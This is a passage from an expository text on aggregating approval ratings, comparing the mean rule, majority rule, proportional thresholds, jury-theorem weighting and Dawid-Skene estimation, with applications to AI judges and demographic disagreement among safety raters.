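Rules other than the mean rule also depend on the batch, although some changes to the batch don't affect their decisions. With counts of 9, 6 and 3, the largest gap rule rejects the item with 6 approvals and the average ballot size rule accepts it. Neither decision changes if the batch gains two items with 0 approvals or two with 10. But if the new items have 8 and 7 approvals, the largest drop is from 6 to 3, so the largest gap rule accepts the item with 6. If both new items have 7 approvals, the average ballot size is 3.2, so the average ballot size rule accepts the three items with 9, 7 and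 7 approvals and rejects the item with 6.

### Evidence from shortlists

The rules that Lackner and Maly study must treat all raters alike and all items alike, never reject an item with more approvals than an accepted one, and accept or reject items with equal counts together. These requirements leave only the length of the shortlist open. The mean rule meets them if it accepts items whose approval count equals the average.

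Lackner and Maly also consider a stability axiom, under which two items get the same verdict if their counts differ by less than a chosen amount. Raters make mistakes, so a small difference in approvals may not reflect a difference in quality. Stability can conflict with accepting every unanimously approved item and rejecting every item that nobody approves. Suppose ten raters give eleven items every count from 10 down to 0, and items must differ by at least 2 approvals to get different verdicts. Each item must then get the same verdict as the next, so the rule has to accept all eleven or reject all eleven.

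The mean rule violates stability. In the teachers' example, it accepts the students with 7 approvals but rejects the one with 6. A rule that stops at the first sufficiently large drop in approvals satisfies stability, and Lackner and Maly prove that it gives the shortest non-empty list compatible with stability and the order of approval. They calculate that, with 100 voters and no other information, the drop should be at least 12 approvals to keep the risk of separating two equally good items to about 10%.

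In an extended version of the study, the researchers simulated batches of 30 items judged by 100 raters. Each item had a true quality between 0 and 1, and each rater approved it with a probability equal to its quality. The researchers then added noise by moving these probabilities towards one half. They generated 1,000 batches at each noise level and measured how long the shortlists were and how often they contained the best item.

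As noise increased, approval voting often missed the best item, while a list of four (or slightly more when items tied) was much more likely to include it. The 50% threshold usually kept the best item until the noise was very high, but it needed long lists. Its lists also became shorter as the raters became less reliable, although a cautious organiser would want longer ones. Only the rule that stopped at the first gap of five produced substantially longer lists as noise increased.

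In another set of simulations, some raters were biased against about half the items, always including the best one. No rule produced longer lists as bias increased. For this case, Lackner and Maly recommended only rules that accept a fixed number of items, because these rules ignore differences in approval among the items they accept, which gives an underrated item a better chance.

They also used 78 shortlists from the Hugo Awards, annual prizes for science fiction, for the years 2018 to 2021. Voters nominate up to five works in each category, and a second vote chooses the winner from the finalists. A list of the seven works with the most nominations always included the eventual winner, partly because a work could win only if the organisers' own procedure had already made it one of about six finalists. The best rules in the comparison also kept every winner, with lists averaging 7.05 works,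 about the same length as a plain top seven.

Fixed percentage thresholds did less well on the Hugo data. The leading work's share of the votes varied greatly between categories, so the same percentage could be easy to reach in one and nearly impossible in another. A threshold set at a percentage of the highest count did much better. This supports using a relative threshold when the general level of approval varies for reasons unrelated to quality, but not the mean in particular.

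Lackner and Maly describe a cut at the average as a sensible variation on a fixed threshold, but they left the mean rule out of their tests because they expected it to select half the items, too many for most shortlists. That expectation is reasonable when the counts are spread evenly around their average, but otherwise the share can be very different, as with the 19 job applicants out of 20. A stronger objection is that an organiser cannot tell in advance how long the list will be.

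Lackner and Maly recommend different rules for different purposes. A fixed number of places, extended when there are ties, suits awards that need a list of a certain length. A fixed threshold suits decisions in which items should not compete, such as election to the Baseball Hall of Fame, which requires 75% approval. When voters judge quality well, Lackner and Maly first recommended stopping at the first large gap. Their extended study adds a target length because this rule often produced longer lists than necessary.

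### Seven axioms for a fixed threshold

A *proportional threshold method* accepts an item when the share of raters who approve it reaches, or in some versions exceeds, a fixed level. In *Approval voting versus proportional threshold methods*, Cato, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) characterise these methods by seven axioms and recommend them for certification, where accepting one item does not affect the chances of another. Examples include admitting members to a club, awarding degrees, and the two-thirds vote by which the United States Senate convicts an impeached president.

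The table compares approval voting and the mean rule on the seven axioms. Cato and colleagues do not discuss the mean rule, but its results follow from the definitions if it accepts items at the average.

| Axiom | Requirement | Approval voting | Mean rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nontriviality | For every group and batch, some combination of ballots leads to an acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymity for a given option | Groups of the same size with the same approval counts get the same outcome | Yes | Yes |
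| Neutrality | Renaming the items only renames the verdicts | Yes | Yes |
| Antitonicity | An accepted item stays accepted if its own marks stay the same and other items lose approvals | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptability | If the rule accepts something, it still accepts something after raters add approvals | Yes | Yes |
| Null option out | Adding an item that nobody approves changes nothing | Yes | No |
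| Biconsistency | If two separate groups both accept an item, the merged group accepts it, and likewise for rejection | No | Yes |

Approval voting violates biconsistency for rejections. Suppose one group gives 5 approvals to item a, 4 to x and 0 to b, and another gives 0 to a, 4 to x and 5 to b. Item x loses in both groups but wins when they merge, with 8 approvals against 5 for each of the others. This is reasonable in a contest, since x is the best compromise, but it would be strange in a certification, where two examining boards have each found that x falls short.

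Cato and colleagues use biconsistency and the other axioms to prove, rather than assume, that the verdict on an item depends only on that item's marks. They first show that a lone rater's ballot decides the outcome. Biconsistency then requires any group to accept the items that all its members approve and reject those that none of them approves. They next show that adding approvals, whether for an accepted item or for others, can never cause that item to be rejected. Antitonicity guarantees the same when approvals are removed from other items, so marks for other items cannot affect the verdict. Each group size must therefore have a minimum number of approvals that an item needs to be accepted.

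Biconsistency also makes these minimum numbers proportional to group size. Suppose three approvals are enough in a group of four. If two such groups each give an item three approvals, both accept it, so the merged group must accept it with six approvals out of eight. A rule that required seven would break the axiom. Cato and colleagues compare many copies of groups of different sizes in this way to show that the same percentage threshold must apply to groups of every size.

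The mean rule satisfies biconsistency because an item's distances from the average add up when groups merge. Only its violation of Null option out keeps it from being a fixed threshold. In the batch with counts of 9, 6 and 3, for example, adding four items with no approvals makes the rule accept the item with 3 approvals, which it had rejected. The proof needs this axiom to show that extra approvals never hurt an accepted item. Under the mean rule, extra approvals for other items can hurt it by raising the average.

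Raters who approve nothing have no effect under either the mean rule or approval voting. If ten such raters join the ten who gave counts of 9, 6 and 3, the verdicts under both rules stay the same, but majority rule rejects all three items because even the most approved has only 9 approvals out of 20. Cato and colleagues argue that these raters should count in a certification, since their ballots give a more accurate picture of how much support an item has. They find the argument weaker when the aim is to choose the best item. Their second theorem characterises approval voting by replacing biconsistency with a version of reinforcement and requiring that ballots with no approvals have no effect.

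Null option out is a useful test of whether the mean rule suits a task. If several weak students join a class, a middling student may well belong in the upper group, so the teachers have good reason to reject the axiom. A safety inspector has no reason to pass a doubtful product because several failed products were added to the inspection, so the axiom fits that task.

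## When ratings are noisy evidence of a right answer

Raters often try to report a fact instead of a preference. A program works or fails, and a patient has a disease or does not, whatever the raters think. Each yes is then a piece of evidence, and the best rule makes the fewest or least harmful mistakes. Dietrich (2006), in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, calls this the epistemic aim and contrasts it with the procedural aim of reflecting the votes fairly. The two aims can conflict, because an epistemic rule may give one rater more weight than another.

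The epistemic aim makes sense only if there is a right answer. When annotators read an ambiguous sentence differently, a majority label may override a defensible minority reading, as *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) points out.

### What the jury theorem assumes

Condorcet's jury theorem supports majority rule on such questions if jurors err independently and all have the same better-than-even chance of being right. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time on a jury of three, about 75% on a jury of 11 and about 98% on a jury of 101. Accuracy rises because the share of correct votes gets closer to 60% as the jury grows, so it almost always exceeds one half on a large jury.

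Votes are rarely independent, even when jurors never talk to each other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, jurors hear the same witnesses, share concepts and methods, and sit in the same noisy room. If one juror is right, the shared evidence was probably sound, which makes the others more likely to be right too. A common fix is to assume only that jurors err independently of one another given that the defendant is guilty, and likewise given that the defendant is innocent. The theorem then needs a stronger assumption about competence, that each juror is right more than half the time both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent.

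Lenient raters fail this condition. Suppose each rater approves 95% of good items and 70% of bad ones, and half the items are good. (The figures for such raters, here and below, are original calculations, not published results.) Each rater is then right about 95% of the good items and 30% of the bad ones, or 62.5% overall. But a majority of ten is right about only 57.5% of the items, if a five-five tie counts as a rejection. Adding more raters lowers this towards 50%, because the majority ends up accepting everything.

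It is still doubtful that jurors' votes are independent within the guilty cases or within the innocent cases, because jurors in the same trial share the same evidence. Making their votes independent would require holding that evidence fixed too. But some evidence is misleading, and when an honest-looking witness lies, most jurors may well be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, but describes the claim that larger groups are more reliable as plausible.

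### Weighing raters of known accuracy

Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, derive the best rule for a decision maker who knows how accurate each rater is. Rater i is right with probability pᵢ, whether the item is good or bad, and the raters err independently. The decision maker also knows the share α of items that are good, the benefit G of accepting a good item instead of rejecting it, and the benefit H of rejecting a bad item instead of accepting it. If xᵢ is +1 for a yes and −1 for a no, the rule with the highest expected benefit accepts an item when

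Σ xᵢ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) + ln(α/(1 − α)) + ln(G/H) > 0.

The proof compares two expected gains. Accepting is better when G × α × P(votes if good) is greater than H × (1 − α) × P(votes if bad). Because the raters err independently, each probability is a product with one factor per rater, and taking logarithms turns the products into the sum above.

A rater's weight is thus the logarithm of their odds of being right. For accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the best rater outweighs the other two combined. Following that rater gives the right answer 90% of the time, while a simple majority of the three is right 79.2% of the time. Simple majority is the best rule when all raters are equally accurate and the last two terms of the formula add up to zero, as they do when good and bad items are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious.

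The last two terms change how many approvals an item needs. Suppose ten raters are each 80% accurate and 90% of the items are good. If both errors are equally bad, five approvals are enough for acceptance. If accepting a bad item is 200 times as bad as rejecting a good one, the rule requires seven. Background knowledge can also outweigh the ratings. If 98% of the items are good and both errors are equally bad, there is no point in asking just two such raters, because the rule accepts the item even when both say no.

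This rule can break three of the four axioms that single out the mean rule. Suppose 90% of items are good, both kinds of error are equally bad, and two raters who are each 80% accurate both reject an item. Given only one of these ratings, the item is still 69% likely to be good, so the rule accepts it, which violates faithfulness. Given both ratings, the probability falls to 36%, so the rule rejects an item it would accept based on either rating alone, which violates consistency. If the raters instead disagree, their ratings offset each other and the item is again 90% likely to be good, so the rule accepts it, although cancellation requires a tie.

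The consistency failure is reasonable because each group's verdict already relies on the knowledge that most items are good, and a merged group should count that knowledge only once. Consistency suits groups that are combining preferences. When ratings are evidence, it is sound only if the acceptance threshold doesn't depend on background knowledge or on one kind of error being worse than the other.

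A group that cannot agree on the share of good items or on how bad each kind of error is can still use the weights. Dietrich derives them from a principle he calls Epistemic Monotonicity. Under this principle, if one set of votes leads to acceptance, any set of votes that makes the item at least as likely to be good must also lead to acceptance. When votes are independent, this determines the weights but not the threshold for acceptance.

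Dietrich's version also covers raters whose accuracy differs between good and bad items. A mark's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability on a good item to its probability on a bad one. For the lenient raters, a yes is worth ln(0.95/0.70) = 0.31 and a no is worth ln(0.05/0.30) = −1.79, so one no offsets almost six yeses.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Someone has to find out how accurate the raters are, for example by testing them on items with known answers. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) gives an AI judge that was right on c of n such items a weight of ln((c + 1)/(n − c + 1)). A judge that was right on 8 of 10 gets 1.10 and one right on 80 of 100 gets 1.35, so a shorter record counts for less at the same rate of correct answers.

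Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do without known answers. They were concerned with errors in patient records when the patient's true response is unavailable. For yes-or-no ratings, their model gives each rater two unknown rates: how often the rater approves good items and how often the rater approves bad ones. It assumes that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed. The estimation alternates between the items and the raters:

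1. Give each item a starting probability of being good, such as its share of yes marks.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate the raters' rates. A rater's approval rate on good items is the sum of the probabilities of the items they approved, divided by the sum for all the items they rated. The rate on bad items uses one minus each probability. The average probability over all items estimates the share of good items.
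3. Use the new rates to update each item. Multiply the share of good items by the probability that each rater would mark a good item as they did. Do the same for the bad case, and divide the good product by the sum of both.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose five raters judge ten items. Raters A and B approve items 1 to 5 and reject items 6 to 10, while the other three approve everything. Majority rule accepts all ten items, since items 6 to 10 each have three approvals out of five. Items 1 to 5 start with a probability of 100%, and items 6 to 10 start at 60%. Step 2 then estimates that 80% of the items are good and that A and B each approve 62.5% of good items and no bad ones. Because the other three raters approve everything, their ratings have no effect in step 3, which lowers the probability for items 6 to 10 to 36%. The next two rounds lower it to 13% and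 then 2%, and further rounds bring it closer to zero.

The pattern of agreement found by the model may not match the truth. If A and B shared a prejudice against items 6 to 10, their ballots and the result would be the same. Which items are labeled "good" and which "bad" also depends on the starting point. Swapping the two labels throughout, along with each rater's two rates, would fit the ratings equally well, so starting from the yes shares assumes that approval is a sign of quality.

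The assumption of independent errors is especially risky for AI judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of at least 0.94 in juries made up of a single Qwen3 model.

### When a cut at the mean beats majority rule

The mean rule gives the same verdicts in the five-rater example without estimating anything. Items 1 to 5 have 5 approvals each and the rest have 3, so the average is 4 and the rule accepts items 1 to 5 and rejects the rest.

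To see when this correction for leniency works, suppose every rater approves a good item with probability a and a bad one with the lower probability b, and let π be the share of good items in a large batch. The average approval rate is about

πa + (1 − π)b,

which lies strictly between b and a whenever the batch contains both kinds. With enough independent raters, the approval rate of each good item settles near a and that of each bad item near b, so the mean rule separates them perfectly. Majority rule does this only if one half also lies between b and a. With rates of 0.95 and 0.70 it accepts everything, and with strict raters whose rates are 0.30 and 0.05 it rejects everything.

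With only ten raters, chance also affects the results. If half the items are good, the average is 8.25 approvals, so an item needs nine to pass. The mean rule then accepts about 91% of the good items and 15% of the bad ones, while majority rule accepts nearly all of the good items and about 85% of the bad ones. If 98% of the items are good, the average rises to 9.45, so a single no is enough to reject an item. The mean rule then rejects about 40% of the good items, while majority rule rejects almost none of them.

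The table compares both rules with the cut that makes the fewest errors.

| Share of good items | Approvals needed under the mean rule | Best number to require | Errors, mean rule | Errors, majority rule | Errors, best cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 10 | 34.6% | 76.5% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 9 | 9 | 11.8% | 42.5% | 11.8% |
| 98% | 10 | 7 | 39.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The mean rule's threshold moves in the wrong direction as the share of good items changes. When good items are common, weaker evidence should be enough to accept one, so the best threshold falls from ten approvals to seven. But the batch average rises, so the mean rule requires more approvals. The two thresholds match when half the items are good, and there the mean rule does as well as any threshold can.

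For these ten raters, the mean rule makes fewer errors than majority rule when less than 80% of the items are good. Above 80%, the average exceeds nine approvals and majority rule makes fewer errors. But even when 98% of the items are good, the mean rule is still better than majority rule if accepting a bad item does more than about 24 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. At a ratio of 24, however, requiring nine approvals does less than half as much harm as either rule.

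Adding raters reduces errors slowly when a batch is mostly good or mostly bad items. On average, a good item's approval rate is above the bar by (1 − π)(a − b). If 98% of the items are good, this margin is 0.005, and keeping wrongful rejections to 5% of the good items would take about 5,000 raters per item. A developer who can estimate the two approval rates and the share of good items should therefore use those estimates to set the bar, as the Dawid-Skene model does. The mean rule is a reasonable substitute when the raters' leniency is unknown and good and bad items are about equally common.

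### Items that are harder to judge

The calculation assumes that all good items are equally easy to recognise. If instead 50% of the batch are ordinary good items with an approval rate of 0.95, 30% are unusual good items with a rate of 0.80, and 20% are bad items with a rate of 0.70, the average is 0.855. Even with unlimited raters, the mean rule then rejects the unusual good items and classifies only 70% of the batch correctly. Majority rule accepts everything and classifies 80% correctly, while a fixed bar of 0.75 would make no errors. If the bad items were persuasive enough to get an approval rate of 0.85, no bar could separate them from the unusual good ones, because raters would approve the bad items more often.

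The Dawid-Skene model has no term for difficulty either. GLAD, a related model, gives each rater an ability and each item a difficulty, and estimates both along with the true labels. But *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that GLAD assumes symmetric errors, so it cannot describe a rater who is accurate on good items but inaccurate on bad ones.

GLAD's formula also makes difficult items confusing but never deceptive. As an item gets harder, a competent rater's chance of being right falls towards one half and no further. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, test models from the theory of examinations that lack this limit. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

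1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A rater of ability 1 is right 27% of the time on an item of difficulty 2, so the model can represent items that most people get wrong. Without an answer key, however, such an item may look just like one that most people got right.

Panels make more errors when the vote is close. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a panel of AI judges checking computer code rejected 33.7% of correct programs when the vote was close and 7.5% otherwise. It accepted 53.6% of incorrect programs when the vote was close and 39.1% otherwise. This is weak evidence that the programs with close votes were harder to judge, since close votes would be wrong more often than clear ones even if every program were equally hard.

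### Measured comparisons

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured leniency in AI judges. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect programs by school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid.

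Majority voting did not fix this. With a threshold of eight votes out of 14, it caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto an item raised this to 30.9%, while 95.5% of the valid feedback still passed. These rates imply that the veto classifies about 90.7% of items correctly, slightly fewer than the 92.5% from accepting everything. The veto is therefore worth using for individual verdicts only if accepting an invalid item is at least about 1.8 times as bad as rejecting a valid one.

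Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. After they repaired missing judgements, their largest error was 4.8 percentage points with majority voting and 2.8 with the veto. A regression that used human labels for five models' feedback to estimate each judge's two rates reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. Choosing four as the number of vetoes also required human labels, so neither improvement came from the votes alone.

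Simulations show how much a Dawid-Skene model can improve on majority voting when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 raters and 1,500 items, half of them positive. Five raters were right 85% to 97% of the time, five were right 58% to 72% of the time, and two were right 50% of the time or less. With three, five or seven votes per item, the Dawid-Skene model labeled six to seven percentage points more items correctly than majority voting. The advantage fell to 3.0 to 3.5 points without the two worst raters. It rose to 8.7 to 10.8 points when raters missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, which is the opposite of the leniency that Jain and colleagues found.

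Results on real ratings are more mixed. Wullschleger and colleagues compared models that include item difficulty with majority voting, Dawid-Skene, GLAD and other methods on six human-labelled datasets with known answers. The models that include item difficulty were more stable than most of the alternatives, but not the best on every dataset. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites three earlier studies in which majority voting did better than Dawid-Skene and GLAD with 10 to 20 fairly good raters. One reason is that a model with many unknown rates can fit noise as if it were differences between raters.

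Another option is to treat the share of approvals as the probability that an item is good, instead of turning it into a verdict. This share is often a poor estimate. If independent raters are each 80% accurate on both good and bad items, about 80% of a large crowd will approve a good item, although the item is then almost certainly good. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) proves that, as a crowd grows, vote shares can match the true frequencies only if the raters' average accuracy approaches 100%. In its tests on 39 human-labelled datasets, vote shares tended to be underconfident and Dawid-Skene probabilities overconfident.

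In one of these datasets, ten people judged whether one text followed from the other in each of 800 pairs. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.9 percentage points for vote shares and 6.8 for Dawid-Skene. When language models judged the same pairs, vote shares had the smaller gap, at 1.5 points compared with 8.9 for Dawid-Skene. These figures measure how far to trust a stated probability, and a method with a large gap can still pick the right label most of the time.

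None of these comparisons tests a cut at the batch average. They also provide little evidence about the lopsided batches in which the mean rule does worst, since very few studies have examined label aggregation when one class is rare, according to *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026). The feedback data from Jain and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how the rule would perform on such a batch. If each of the 14 judges approved 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones, and 92.5% of the items were valid, the average would be about 13.2 approvals. The mean rule would then accept only unanimously approved items, and if the judges erred independently, it would reject about 44% of the valid feedback.

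## Testing the axioms on real pools of human raters

The theorem for yes-or-no ballots assumes that every rater marks every item. Few annotation projects work that way, because there are too many items for one person to read. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) put the usual number at three to five raters per conversation. Their own data are two sets of safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. In one set, 123 people each rated all 350 conversations, so every ballot was complete. In the other, each of 990 conversations received 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people.

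Ballots are usually partial, because each person rates only some of the items. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) collected harm ratings from 637 people on 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image a model generated from it, but each person saw only about 50 pairs.

### When raters see different items

With partial ballots, an item's approval count depends on how many people saw it. Suppose 6 of 20 raters approve one response, and all 5 raters of another approve it. The average count is 5.5, so the mean rule accepts the first response, with 30% approval, and rejects the second, with 100%.

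Using approval shares instead of counts solves this problem but creates another. In the table below, two pools of raters judge items A and B, and the mean rule compares each item's share with the average share.

| | Item A | Item B | Average share | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool one | 1 of 1 (100%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 95% | A |
| Pool two | 1 of 10 (10%) | 0 of 1 (0%) | 5% | A |
| Merged | 2 of 11 (18%) | 9 of 11 (82%) | 50% | B |

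Both pools accept A and reject B, but the merged pool does the opposite, so the rule breaks consistency. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, happens because most marks for B come from pool one, where approval is common, and most marks for A come from pool two, where approval is rare.

Which verdict to trust depends on why the pools differ. If the raters in pool two are stricter, the comparisons within each pool are fairer and the merged shares are misleading. If the two pools are equally strict, the merged shares are much better evidence, because A's lead in each pool depends on one rater's mark. We can't tell from the shares alone which explanation is right.

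Majority rule avoids the reversal because it depends only on an item's own marks. When pools merge, the item's surplus of yes marks over no marks is the sum of its surpluses in each pool, regardless of which raters saw it, so majority rule stays consistent on partial ballots.

The mean rule also stops correcting for leniency when raters see only some of the items. A rater who approves all 1,000 items has no effect on the outcome, because every count and the average rise by one. But a rater who sees only 50 of them and approves them all raises those 50 counts by one and the average by only 0.05. Each of the 50 items gains 0.95 relative to the average, while the other 950 lose 0.05. Random assignment, which Rastogi and colleagues used, spreads lenient raters evenly in the long run, but with five raters per item, some items will still get an unusually lenient panel.

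One repair is to subtract from each mark the rater's approval rate over the items they saw. An all-yes ballot then again contributes nothing. The adjusted marks add up when pools merge, so accepting the items with a positive total is consistent. *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?* (2016) describes a similar method for rankings, in which each grader ranks a small bundle of k exam papers and awards k points to the best, k − 1 to the next, and so on. An exam paper that appears in more bundles collects more points, so this method also needs each exam paper to appear in the same number of bundles, or scores that sum to zero for each grader.

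The repaired rule discards marks from raters who marked only one item, because their adjusted mark is always zero. In the example with items A and B, at most one rater in each pool can have marked both, so the rule uses at most four of the 22 marks. It can never accept B, even if the pools are equally strict and 9 of 11 against 2 of 11 is strong evidence in B's favour. The rule loses little evidence when each rater sees 50 items, but a lot when each sees two or three.

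The repair also violates cancellation. Suppose one rater approves x and rejects y, a second sees only x and rejects it, and a third sees only y and approves it. Each item has one yes and one no, but only the first rater's marks still count after the adjustment, so the rule accepts x and rejects y. None of the versions of the mean rule considered here keeps all its good properties on partial ballots, since using counts favors items that more raters see, using shares violates consistency, and using adjusted marks violates cancellation.

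### One bar for items with different risks

Neutrality requires the same standard for every item in the batch. That is hard to defend when some mistakes do much more damage than others. Let c be the harm from accepting a bad item, r the harm from rejecting a good one, and q the probability that the item is good. Accepting does less expected harm when (1 − q) × c is less than q × r, which means

q > c/(c + r).

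For a pasta recipe, accepting a bad answer may be about as harmful as rejecting a good one, so the developer should accept the recipe whenever it is more likely good than bad. For instructions on mixing cleaning chemicals, accepting a bad answer may be 19 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, so the developer should accept only if the probability that the answer is good is above 95%. A neutral rule can't apply both standards in one batch.

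A defender of neutrality can reply that the axiom only rules out favouring one item over another when they differ in name alone, and dangerous items differ from safe ones in more than name. The developer can sort the items into classes and apply a neutral rule within each. This answers the objection to the axiom but not to the mean rule, because judging a class as a separate batch has very different effects from giving it a separate acceptance threshold.

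Suppose ten raters review four answers about chemicals, which get 5, 4, 2 and 1 approvals, and four recipes, which get 10, 9, 9 and 8. In a single batch the average is 6, so the mean rule accepts all the recipes and rejects all the answers about chemicals. If the developer splits the batch by class, the average for chemicals drops to 3, and the rule accepts the answers with 5 and 4 approvals. The average for recipes rises to 9, so the rule rejects the recipe with 8. The more careful procedure therefore accepts an answer that six of the ten raters rejected. Separate fixed thresholds, such as nine approvals for chemicals and six for recipes, give the cautious result of rejecting every answer about chemicals, and they still accept every recipe.

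Some evidence suggests that one standard performs unevenly across types of content. Rastogi and colleagues compared their large pool of raters with the majority vote of people trained in safety policy and with two automatic classifiers. The trained raters and both classifiers missed many of the images that the larger pool found biased. The trained raters missed fewer of the sexually explicit or violent images. The comparison treats the larger pool as correct, so it can't show which side was mistaken. Still, a standard that suits explicit images may be wrong for stereotypes.

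Someone also has to assign each item to a class. Rastogi and colleagues re-tagged some images by hand because the original tags did not specify, for example, which group a biased image was about. An item in the wrong class is judged against the wrong threshold, no matter how careful its raters are.

### How much do groups of raters disagree?

The mean rule and majority rule both count every rater equally. Equal weighting matters little if disagreement is random, since errors in both directions tend to offset each other, but it matters more if some kinds of people regularly object to things that others accept.

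Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed the DICES ratings in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. In one conversation they discuss, a user suggests looking for a "lynching tree", and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of 104 raters in the United States, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Because these groups are small, the gap of 34 percentage points has a margin of error of about 27 points either way. The researchers chose the conversation as an illustration, so it shouldn't be taken as typical.

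Average differences across a whole dataset are much smaller. Rastogi and colleagues calculated the probability that a rater from one group would give a higher harm score than a rater from another, where 0.5 means no difference. It was 0.57 for Black over White raters, 0.55 for women over men, and 0.503 for the youngest generation over the oldest. When raters were asked how harmful *other* people would find the image, the first two figures fell to 0.53 and 0.52.

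Small average differences between groups can still change verdicts. The same researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and looked for images that the group usually flagged and the others usually passed. Of the 450 images in the bias category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged between 24 and 28 that the other raters passed. That is about 6% of the category, which matters more to a company that wants no serious failures than to one that only needs roughly correct labels.

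Raters' backgrounds explain only part of their disagreement. Agreement was low in both projects, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Yet *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), which compared five datasets, found only a weak demographic signal in the DICES ratings and stronger signals in toxicity and politeness ratings. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier studies found that moral values and individual rating habits predict safety labels better than demographic groups do. Researchers still use demographics as a proxy because those traits are expensive to measure. A survey, *Beyond Consensus: Perspectivist Modeling and Evaluation of Annotator Disagreement in NLP* (2026), warns against inferring an individual's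 ratings from a group's average.

The direction of disagreement also varies. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected six toxicity ratings for each of 6,822 posts, three from members of the group the post was about and three from outsiders. The two groups of raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts. For posts about women, Black people, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, outsiders were more likely to see harm that members did not, while for posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. Giving the affected group more say would therefore make moderation more permissive in some cases and stricter in others.

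Part of that 27.5% must be noise. If 80% of members and 80% of outsiders would call a post toxic, the majority votes of a random panel of three from each group would still disagree about 19% of the time. The score distributions differ by more than chance would explain, but panels of three are too small to show which individual disagreements reflect a real difference between the groups.

Noise also doesn't explain every label that a majority overrules. For *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), an expert read 100 posts from each of two datasets and judged whether the minority's label was a mistake or a valid reading. The expert judged most of them valid. One expert's opinion is weak evidence. The researchers used a language model as a second opinion, and its labels matched about 87% of the expert's.

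### Should every rater count equally?

Duddy and colleagues prove a theorem in which equal weight for raters follows from cancellation and consistency, so anyone who wants unequal weights must reject one of those axioms. Fixed weights require giving up only cancellation. If an expert's ballot counts three times and everyone else's once, the weighted scores still add up when groups merge, the result for a lone rater still matches their ballot, and the same standard still applies to every item. Cancellation fails, as intended, because the expert's yes no longer ties with one layperson's no.

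The argument for giving experts more weight is that they know things other raters do not. In the DICES data, in-house safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the 350 conversations. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe that the crowd called safe, and the reverse happened for only 4%. Weighting experts heavily would therefore make the verdicts much stricter, but not necessarily more accurate. These experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may be applying rules that the crowd never learned.

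Experts also disagree with one another. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) compared three mental health experts who rated AI responses for safety. The strictest and the most lenient differed on average by about 1.25 standard deviations, which is a very large gap for people rating the same responses.

Subtracting each expert's average would remove the differences in their average ratings, but the experts also disagreed about which qualities go together in a good response. The correlation between ratings of empathy and ratings of respect for professional boundaries was 0.90 for one expert and 0.05 for another. Giving experts extra weight would therefore favor the views of the particular experts the developer hired.

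Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue for listening to the people a statement targets, even though they may be a small fraction of the raters, because they bear most of the harm and usually have more relevant experience. These reasons are distinct, since someone can have a strong claim to be heard about an insult without being a better judge of how others will take it. A project to predict offence needs only the second reason, relevant experience.

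The researchers found that information about raters helps to predict their scores. Adding demographic details and answers to a short survey reduced a model's average error for individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.69 points on a five-point scale. Adding only race, social media use and whether the rater thought toxic posts were a problem reduced the error to 0.79. These results don't establish whose rating should prevail.

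Weighting the affected group departs further from the axioms than weighting experts, because the raters who get extra weight change from item to item. Muslim raters would count extra for a post about Muslims, and women for a post about women. If every rater swapped their ratings of two such posts, the verdicts might not swap, so the rule breaks neutrality as well as cancellation.

Another option is to reject an item whenever most members of any group object. This protects small groups but breaks consistency. Suppose there are two pools, each with three members of group A and three of group B. Two members of group A object in the first pool, two members of group B object in the second, and nobody else objects. The rule rejects the item in both pools. When the pools are merged, only two of the six members of each group object, so the rule accepts it.

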